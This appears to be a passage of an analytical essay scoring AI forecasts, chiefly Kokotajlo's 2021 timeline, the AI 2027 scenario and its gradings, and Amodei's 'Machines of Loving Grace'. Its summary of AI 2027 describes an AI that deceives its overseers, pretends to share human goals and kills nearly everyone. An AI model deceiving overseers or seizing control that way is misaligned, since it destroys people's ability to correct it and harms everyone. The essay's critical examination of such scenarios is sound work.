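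Researchers also spent much of 2025 building situations in which an AI could gain by treachery and arguing about what the results meant, much as in the story. A smaller prediction for that year was that an AI would turn out to have written most of a popular LessWrong post. That seems to have failed, since neither Collier nor Kokotajlo could remember a case.

The 2026 entry begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned," and both of them thought this was right. They said so while the year was still under way, but later events support them. Claude's coding work at Anthropic is the sort of serious economic work that Kokotajlo had in mind. But the assistants are not the gaming companions he imagined, with a new version each month that could play more games with its owner. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, in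 about 112,000 steps. Kokotajlo now says he should have done the calculation, because processing video is expensive and a chatbot that plays Minecraft would bring in little extra money.

The chip shortage of 2026 is real, but it continues an earlier one that new factories end in 2024 in the story. Collier says that nearly all the factories were late and the shortage got worse. The 2025 grader counted seven that had opened since 2022, none of which could make the most advanced chips. Collier raised with Kokotajlo the common objection that forecasters who are bullish about AI underestimate how long physical things take. He rejected it, pointing out that he had also predicted there would be no self-driving cars.

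The story was partly right about how chatbots would talk about their feelings. Kokotajlo says companies first had their chatbots flatly deny having feelings and then moved away from this, as in the story. But in the story, market pressure pushes every Western company towards the same soulful chatbot. In reality, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have given their models quite different characters, and Collier thinks Anthropic and xAI did so out of conviction. Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably given market pressure too much weight.

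### Why the propaganda did not come

From skimming the results, the grader had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. Arb found the same pattern in its figures for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Kokotajlo's claims about society had a mixed record, however. He did badly on what governments, parties and companies would choose to do with AI, but well on how widely people would use it. If anything, he was too cautious about use. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, but told Collier that there were already billions.

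The timeline's largest failure is its account of AI propaganda, which runs through three of the five years. Kokotajlo said that he had "basically missed this". His usual explanation is that powerful institutions were slower to use AI for propaganda than he had feared, but in the interview he began to doubt it. Another is that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and to steer public debate through moderation, and he assumed the trend would continue. The practice then fell out of favour, and some of the companies began supporting Donald Trump. Training a model to change minds is also technically difficult, because a company has to measure whether each user's mind has changed, and chatbot companies mostly can't.

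Collier suggested another, that developers find it hard to give a model a political slant at all. She said models from different companies, even Chinese ones, give similar answers to many controversial questions because they learn from similar texts.

Kokotajlo has not given up the prediction entirely. He thinks the effect could be negligible, or as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Hidden persuasion may go unnoticed, but the story also predicted a change that nobody could overlook. By 2026, most people would stay inside one of four ideological territories online. Elon Musk did buy Twitter, and Trump did found Truth Social, but Kokotajlo notes that plenty of left-wing users stayed on Twitter. He also accepts that AI wasn't needed to trigger these changes.

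### How surprising the correct claims were in 2021

In 2025, Astral Codex Ten said of the timeline's author, "He got it all right," but conceded that the chip controls and the Diplomacy AI had both come in 2022, earlier than in the story, and that the predicted propaganda hadn't come. The blog's author had helped write AI 2027 and was introducing it to readers, so he had a reason to be generous. Judging the praise also requires knowing how many of the correct claims were already common opinion among people who followed AI.

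The 2025 grading allows a rough estimate. The grader rated each claim's difficulty on Arb's scale, where 1 means generally known, 2 expert consensus, 3 speculative but on trend, 4 above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 prescient. Multiplying a claim's correctness by its difficulty gives its score, and the average score was 3.37. Dividing by the average correctness gives the typical difficulty of what Kokotajlo got right, with fully correct claims counting twice as much as partly correct ones:

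3.37 / 1.43 ≈ 2.4

(With 1.34, the figure from the table, the result is 2.5.) So the correct claims were, on average, between expert consensus and a speculative extension of the trend. The same calculation for Asimov gives 2.50 / 0.82 ≈ 3.0. Kokotajlo was right more often than Asimov, but about easier things, and over three years instead of an average of 36. None of Kokotajlo's seven wrong claims had a difficulty below 3, so he was wrong only where he went beyond the consensus.

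The grader set these difficulties in 2025, when much of what had happened probably seemed more obvious than it would have in 2021, so the true figure may be higher. But Kokotajlo has said that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic told him in 2021 that the essay seemed about right, which suggests a lower figure.

He also took part of the trend, the cost of training, from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, with some adjustments. A later review of her forecast, which a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, found it close on spending and the price of computation, but far too low on improvements in algorithms. She had assumed gains of 30% a year, while the review's figure was 200%. Kokotajlo assumed faster gains than Cotra, tenfold between 2020 and 2025, or about 58% a year, but 200% a year compounds to about 240-fold over five years. This fits the grader's view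 that the essay, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do.

Some predictions still stand out, such as that AI companies would earn back training costs of over $100 million within a year or so. Few people expected this in 2021, but according to Collier, OpenAI's annual revenue was running at about $2 billion by the end of 2023. Kokotajlo's biggest miss was on propaganda, where he shared a fear that was common in 2021 even among people sceptical of AI. His record seems to show good judgement more than unique foresight, because he took the expectations of a small, well-informed group more seriously than most of its members did and wrote them down with dates.

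### Picking out a winner afterwards

Other people were also writing down futures. By October 2021 AI Impacts had held two small workshops for such stories and had begun collecting them, according to its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). That same year Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, predicted on an online forum that Elon Musk would return to building advanced AI in 2023. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, as TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* recounts. Another forum user published a timeline for 2022 to 2025 and graded it in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), writing "I certainly failed a lot", though some of it had gone better than expected. Readers looking for a good forecaster in 2026 will find the people whose stories came true, whether by skill or by luck.

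A timeline that looks this good four years later is stronger evidence of its writer's skill if luck rarely produces one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people wrote timelines in 2021 and five of them were skilled. If each skilled writer had a 50% chance of producing such a timeline and each unskilled writer had a 5% chance, the skilled writers would produce 2.5 on average and the other 95 would produce 4.75. Only about a third of the impressive timelines would then come from skilled writers. If the unskilled writers' chance were 1%, they would produce 0.95 on average, and the skilled writers' share would rise to over 70%.

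How much the essay's record proves depends mostly on how likely a writer was to match it by luck. No one gets 19 of 35 claims right by guessing at random, but these claims aren't independent. Many of them follow from a single prediction, that language models would keep improving as companies spent more on them. A writer who predicted this in 2021 for poor reasons would have got many of the same claims right.

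Kokotajlo challenged his critics to show a better story written in 2021. That is a fair reply to anyone who mocks his errors, but it can't establish his skill, because the lack of a rival may only mean that few people tried. If very few did, luck is a less likely explanation for his success, but nobody knows how many timelines people wrote and forgot. When Collier asked him how far his record should move her towards trusting him, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

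The published years also leave out his boldest claim, the takeover that he had drafted for 2027. He used the same reasoning for the takeover as for the gradual changes in the published years, but only the gradual changes have been tested. AI 2027 is a better test of his skill in one respect, because readers had already singled him out as a forecaster before any of its dates arrived.

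## AI 2027: a month-by-month scenario and its measured pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the sequel that Kokotajlo had held back in 2021, came out on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to December 2027, when the company's AI becomes much better than the best human at every cognitive task, and then continues past 2030. The early chapters cover several months each, and those for 2027 cover a single month each. The scenario also includes many numbers, such as benchmark scores, revenues and computing power, which its authors have used since early 2026 to estimate how fast the real world is moving through the story.

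### How the authors built it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote about the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They mention one restart on the website but many in the PDF edition. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

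Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They first reached the "race" ending, in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful course from the same premises. The two endings diverge in October 2027, when a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 on whether to keep using an AI that may be deceiving them. They found the second ending harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. Writing towards a good outcome is closer to choosing an ending and working backwards, the method Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021.

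AI 2027 is named for its authors' most likely single year for AGI, not their median. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's own median for the "intelligence explosion", when AI improves AI at a runaway pace, moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, so Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a 20% chance that events would move at least as quickly. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the project's timelines forecast, expected the first big milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

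Asking "what happens next?" also tends to produce early dates. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking eighteen. If the writer picks the more likely duration every time, the story takes 30 months. But the chance that all five steps take six months is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the most likely total is 54 months, with two slow steps. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had some protection against this because they took the date of their first milestone from a separate forecast.

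### How a coding AI leads to superintelligence

Up to the end of 2026, the authors mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027 AI research itself speeds up, because AI does more and more of it. Four milestones mark the way:

- The superhuman coder (March 2027) does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies.
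- The superhuman AI researcher (August 2027) does the same for every cognitive task in AI research.
- The superintelligent AI researcher (November 2027) is vastly better at AI research than the best human.
- Artificial superintelligence (December 2027) is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier takes into account the time experiments take to run, but it covers only progress from better algorithms, not from extra computing power.

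| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Codes very fast but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Almost matches the best research engineers, with weak judgement about what to study | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research, with some help from the best humans | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
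| September 2027 | A successor that outperforms every human at AI research | 50 |

In the scenario's June 2027, the multiplier is 10, so OpenBrain makes ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress in one month. Algorithms normally account for about half of AI progress and computing power for the other half. Computing power is still growing at its usual speed, so total progress is (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast as normal. AI 2027 rounds this to about five.

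AI 2027 estimates how long each step between milestones would take with only humans working on the software, then shortens it according to how much AI speeds up the work. If AI speeds up the work by a factor of 4 from March to May 2027 and 10 in June and July, OpenBrain makes 3 × 4 + 2 × 10 = 32 months of human-only progress in five months. If the factor stayed at 4, the same progress would take eight months. At 2 it would take sixteen, so the superhuman researcher would arrive in July 2028 instead of August 2027.

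In the scenario, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of its AI by March 2027, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders would at 30 times human speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still need computing power and each additional coder helps less. A larger speedup requires "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running, which the company lacks. Because code is now easy to produce, OpenBrain can build training environments that teach this too, and the speedup rises from 4 times to 50 times in six months.

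This is probably the most doubtful step in the argument. If taste improves slowly, a company could have almost unlimited coding labour and still not get much beyond a multiplier of 4. The authors also accept that faster research uses up the available discoveries sooner. They suggest that with a multiplier of 100, the cost of training a given model might halve every few days, but only five to ten times before progress levelled off.

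Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. A scenario that takes both seriously will be slow. In AI 2027, better algorithms largely overcome the limits on progress in 2027, before the limits on automation have had much effect. The authors describe this pace as roughly their median guess once the change starts, but they think it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so a change that takes one year in the story could take ten weeks or five years.

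### Work, medicine and daily life in the two endings

Both endings share a history up to October 2027. In late 2026, AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, and the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, though people who can manage teams of AIs earn a lot. The stock market gains 30% that year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027 OpenBrain announces it has achieved AGI and sells a cheap version. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, small teams make polished video games in a month, and 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend. The government responds with job training and unemployment insurance.

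In the race ending, a superintelligent AI called Agent-5 reaches the public by mid-2028. People lose their jobs, but AI systems advising the government manage the change so well that people "are happy to be replaced". New medicines arrive weekly, and the US drug regulator approves them faster than ever, though still very slowly by an AI's standards. Displaced workers move to special economic zones for high salaries and build factories, following an AI's instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. In 2029 almost everyone lives on a luxurious basic income, most diseases have cures, and poverty has ended. In mid-2030 the AI, which has only pretended to share human goals, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

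In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down the deceptive AI and returns to a system whose written reasoning humans can follow. This slows its progress, and the multiplier falls from 70 to 20. Congress passes a few payments to displaced workers, like those made during the COVID pandemic. OpenBrain then builds superintelligence that does what its overseers want. By 2029, robots are common, many diseases have cures, and basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty, while people who own the right AI investments become enormously rich. Alexander wrote that power would by default go to a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch, and called the result "technofeudalism".

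The two endings of AI 2027 describe similar daily life in 2029. In both, jobs disappear, the state pays people generously, and medicine improves enormously. The endings differ in who controls the AI and whether people survive the following year. AI 2027 therefore covers uncertainty about whether AI will share human goals, but hardly any about adoption speed, which is very high in both endings.

AI 2027 supports its rapid robot growth with a comparison to car factories. During the Second World War, governments converted car factories to make tanks and planes, and a car factory today takes less than a year to produce cars that together weigh about as much as the factory. AI 2027 concludes that a robot economy run by superintelligence might double in about a year, or faster if it can trade with humans. In the scenario, economic growth accelerates by a factor of about 32. The present economy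 doubles about every twenty years, so it would end up doubling every seven or eight months.

AI 2027 gives much less support for its account of how society accepts the loss of work. One reader of the blog Second Thoughts complained that the story "massively underestimates" the civil unrest that mass unemployment would cause, and expected voters in both parties to demand that the government close the AI companies. In the story, superintelligent advisers calm the public, but nobody can check in 2026 whether such advisers could do that. The objection seems strongest for the months before the advisers arrive, when jobs are already disappearing and OpenBrain's net approval is −35%.

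### The timelines model and its critics

AI 2027 relied heavily on time horizons to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that horizons for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could reach 80% reliability by March 2027 on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

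The words "kept speeding up" make a large difference. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the horizon would double just under six times in the 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027, growing by a factor of about 54. An AI that started with one-hour tasks would end up with 54-hour tasks, a bit more than a working week.

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, especially of the version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

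4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether the AI starts out able to do one-second tasks or one-hour tasks. The curve therefore gives an early date almost regardless of how capable present systems are, and titotal saw little evidence for choosing that curve. The critique also pointed out that a graph the authors had shared didn't match their model. Lifland, replying for the authors, acknowledged mistakes but defended the accelerating curve. He thought the trend had to steepen at some point because an AI that can do any task a human can do has no finite time horizon. That is a reason to expect a steeper curve eventually, but it doesn't show that the steepening had begun by 2025.

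In July 2025 the authors announced changes to the forecast that moved its median back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced the faulty curve on the website. Lifland had not fully trusted the model even at publication. The model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain errors he didn't know about. He later said 2030 looked more accurate.

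### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026 the authors compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They graded 15 numerical predictions, on topics including benchmarks, time horizons, money, computing power and how much AI speeds up AI research. They expressed the result as a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story, so 0.5 means that real progress is half as fast. This multiplier is separate from the research multiplier inside the story.

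| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company (OpenAI) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench was the clearest disappointment. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5. Participants in a separate 2025 forecasting survey also overestimated progress on the test, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%.

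METR's 80% time horizon was growing either slightly faster or much more slowly than predicted, depending on the baseline. It grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve they had published. The first comparison is more informative about the model. However, readers in April 2025 saw the published curve, so the second is arguably better for scoring the authors as public forecasters.

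The lowest score was for research speed-up. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* attributes this mainly to the authors lowering their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original one for the start. *Second Thoughts* put the score at 17% and called research speed-up the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the slope of the line was about what they had expected but the whole line was lower. His explanation makes the score less alarming, but it also means that AI was helping less than he had thought when he wrote the scenario.

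The authors estimated that reality was moving at between 58 and 66% of the scenario's pace, or roughly 65%, by summarising each category of predictions and then combining the categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, so that category has more influence on the mean. In a hypothetical case where the seven computing predictions scored 100% and the other eight scored 50%, the mean over predictions would be 73%, while the mean over five categories, one at 100% and four at 50%, would be 60%.

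The authors preferred the category figures because they are mainly uncertain about how much ability a given amount of computing power produces, and benchmarks and time horizons measure ability directly. That seems reasonable, and it isn't self-serving, since it gives them the lower score. But the gap between 58% and 84% comes entirely from different ways of averaging the same 15 results.

A pace multiplier turns easily into dates. The takeoff in the story starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends in December 2027, 32 months after it:

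- Start: 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, so late 2027.
- End: 32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months, so mid-2029.

The authors then moved both dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because dividing by 0.65 assumes that the causes of progress keep growing as they have so far, whereas they expected growth in computing power for training and in the number of human researchers to slow. To estimate the effect, they set up their newer computer model so that takeoff happened at the earlier dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown. The model leaves out AI that improves chip design, and including it would shorten the takeoff.

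The authors judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. AI agents appeared in 2025 and struggled to find a wide public, while coding agents took off. However, the story made OpenBrain's lead too large. It puts rivals three to nine months behind, but the authors estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader added that the public now seemed to get the best coding models about a month after the companies did. This matters for the later chapters, in which OpenBrain keeps its best AI to itself for months while it pulls ahead.

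### The forecasts of 2026

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

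Most of the change came from time horizons. After METR published an improved version of its tests and new models kept to the fast trend seen since 2024, the forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, based on his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. This removes more than one and a half doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

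In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario, published another update. It moved its forecasts slightly earlier and estimated that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue had risen strongly since February, and Kokotajlo said in the *Second Thoughts* comments that it had overtaken the scenario. But the group had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and older predictions about computing power. Part of the rise from 65% therefore comes from changing which predictions were counted.

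The largest numerical miss in August was public attention. The authors' chosen survey showed no increase, although they believe AI has become far more prominent and wonder whether they picked the wrong one. Among the descriptive claims, they thought the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or made a national effort to acquire computing power for them. The predicted gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was close to the measured gap of seven.

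Kokotajlo calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. These dates seem early, because the superhuman coder comes 23 months into the story, and 23 / 0.75 gives about 31 months, or November 2027. His dates fit if the automated coder, which is an easier milestone, arrives about 20 months into the story, near the end of 2026. In that case, a small change in the definition of the milestone moves the date as much as a large change in the pace.

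The dates in the August update apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, a condition that earlier forecasts had left open. A delay caused by regulation would not count against the updated forecasts.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development, so evidence of this should count for more than evidence about revenue or data centres. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 90% of the company's merged code, but this doesn't show how much slower the same engineers would be without Claude. The AI Futures Project calls this speedup "coding uplift". An uplift of 2 means that engineers get coding done twice as fast with AI as without it.

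Estimates of the uplift from AI differ widely. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later METR study put uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's own staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 4 in April 2026 with a newer model, Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2.

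The group's simplest method assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thinks it doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that leads to spring 2028. With his other two numbers unchanged, the other estimates of present uplift give very different dates:

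| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR, low end) | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 (METR, high end) | 6.6 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 2.7 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

The doubling time is just as uncertain. Taken at face value, the Anthropic surveys show uplift minus one rising from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which means it doubled every two months. The group lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend. It acknowledges that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that a constant bias would not change the trend. This argument holds only if the surveys are comparable, but the first figure is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude's coding tool and the second is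 a geometric mean.

The group also forecast when the automated coder would arrive from time horizons and from revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people guessed the parameters for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own values for uplift.

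Even a large coding uplift would speed up research as a whole much less, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the project still takes 60% + 10% = 70% of the original time, so it goes about 1.4 times as fast. In AI 2027, AI software research as a whole goes 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. In February its authors thought that even a coding uplift of 2, which a survey of Anthropic staff had found, implied an overall research speedup well below 2.

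None of this shows yet whether the acceleration can sustain itself, which requires each improvement to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries. The Second Thoughts reader who expected more civil unrest also described AI 2027 as two stories, a gradual one until early 2027 and then a massive leap, and argued that the first doesn't imply the second. The blog's author similarly argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a slower, messier course mostly agree about what happens before powerful AGI. Lifland replied that useful evidence would appear before then, though perhaps nothing conclusive. He and his co-authors had already written in February that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

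In the scenario, research taste is the skill that holds OpenBrain back after it automates coding. According to the August update, preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans at this skill, and Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves partly because of them. But the tests use tasks whose answers researchers can verify. In the story, taste is hard to train because feedback on research decisions is slow, and these tests may leave out much of that difficulty.

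## "Machines of Loving Grace": a century of medical progress in a decade

In both endings of AI 2027, superintelligence brings cures for many or most diseases within about two years. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, allows more time and gives more detailed reasoning. Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and has worked in biology and neuroscience. He predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

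### When the clock starts

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, a term Amodei prefers to AGI. He means a system that:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing
- can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment
- works on its own for hours, days or weeks
- has no body, but can operate laboratory equipment and robots
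- runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which can work separately or together.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, because it has to beat the best people in a field, while AGI only has to match ordinary workers.

The essay's forecast is conditional on powerful AI arriving and on everything going right with it. Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. On an aggressive schedule, he wrote, the medical results would arrive 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036. He gives no probabilities and calls his predictions guesses.

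Amodei's forecast period starts when powerful AI arrives, but he doesn't say how anyone would recognise that. An AI system might meet the last four conditions years before it meets the first, which is the hardest to test. If people disagree by three or four years about when powerful AI arrived, they may also disagree about whether the forecast failed.

### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei rejects the idea that a superintelligent system would transform the world within days, and also the idea that extra intelligence would add very little. He compares the situation to an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing much from hiring more pilots. Once intelligence is plentiful, something else will be scarce, and he lists five candidates:

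- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but lack the measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **People and institutions.** Laws, rules for clinical trials and habits all slow things down.
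- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

His next premise is that a few major discoveries, about one a year by his estimate, arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. The discoveries also often came from small projects that few people believed in. Because many of them don't depend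 on one another, millions of AI copies could pursue them in parallel. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years of work would produce 50 to 100 years of progress.

I don't think these reasons establish a tenfold speedup, though they are suggestive. The same names may recur partly because successful scientists get the money and the best laboratories. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity only in hindsight, and a fair count would include all the odd bacterial sequences that led nowhere.

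The words "more than half" also matter. Suppose major discoveries account for exactly half of progress, and AI makes them ten times as fast but leaves the other half alone. Progress as a whole then speeds up by

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

and ten years bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. To get the full factor of ten, Amodei has to assume that the rest of biology and medicine speeds up too, and he does say that it "mostly follows" from the big discoveries.

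Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would require a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. This is because some delays are fixed. More copies of an AI can run more projects at once, but each project still has to wait for its cells to grow.

Biologists have objected that these waits are longer and more numerous than Amodei implies. In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), McCarty shares Amodei's hopes and accepts his list of limits, but argues that many current bottlenecks are biophysical, not computational. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. A project that needs 100 such week-long steps in sequence takes about two years, no matter who plans it.

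Amodei could answer that a brilliant planner would need fewer steps. The two seem to disagree mainly about how many experiments an AI could skip by reasoning, and McCarty's examples suggest that it could currently skip few. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a gene from a plant will produce a working protein in a bacterium. When scientists deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared entirely normal. McCarty concludes that AI first needs much better data about cells, which only experiments can provide.

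He also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket into the cell cultures. Rodriques expects people to stay closely involved until a robot can notice an unexpected oily film in a dish. This is a better argument against full automation than against Amodei, whose AI can also instruct human technicians and might have suspected the gasket sooner.

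### What Amodei expects medicine to achieve

| Area | Prediction for the 5 to 10 years | His caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving microbes may persist, and poverty may limit access |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing cures most existing cases | Diseases that affect cells throughout the body may take longest |
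| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure are harder |
| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | Nobody may know within the period that it has happened |

He also expects better treatments for heart disease, diabetes and autoimmune disease, and control over weight, appearance and reproduction. Everyday problems such as anxiety, anger and poor concentration would become treatable, and an AI coach might help people change their habits.

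Amodei supports the cancer prediction by noting that death rates are falling by about 2% a year. Over a century, that trend would reduce them by 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, which is enough to eliminate "most cancer", as he says. But the 95% reduction he predicts would take 148 years at the same rate, longer than the century of progress he expects in a decade.

The lifespan prediction depends even more on a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei argues that another doubling would fit this trend. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, which can't add many more years now that few children die. He grants that slowing ageing would require different methods, but trusts that scientists would find them. Kurzweil also extended a trend in lifespan, and his prediction for 2019 was more than 21 years too high.

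### One drug from target to patient

A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that the drug is meant to act on. Researchers look for a compound that affects the target, test it in cells and animals, and then test it in people in three phases. Rentosertib has gone further through this process than most drugs designed with AI. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal.

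| Stage | What researchers need to find out | Usual time or success rate | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate drug | Which compound is worth testing in people | 3 to 5 years | About 18 months |
| Phase I | Whether it is safe and how the body handles it | 40 to 65% pass | Began in 2021, with 78 healthy people in the main trial |
| Phase II | Whether it seems to work, and at what dose | About 40% pass | 71 patients for 12 weeks, published in 2025 |
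| Phase III | Whether it works in a larger, longer trial | | 320 patients for 52 weeks, first dose in 2026 |
| Approval | Whether the regulator accepts the evidence | | 2029 or 2030 if all goes well |

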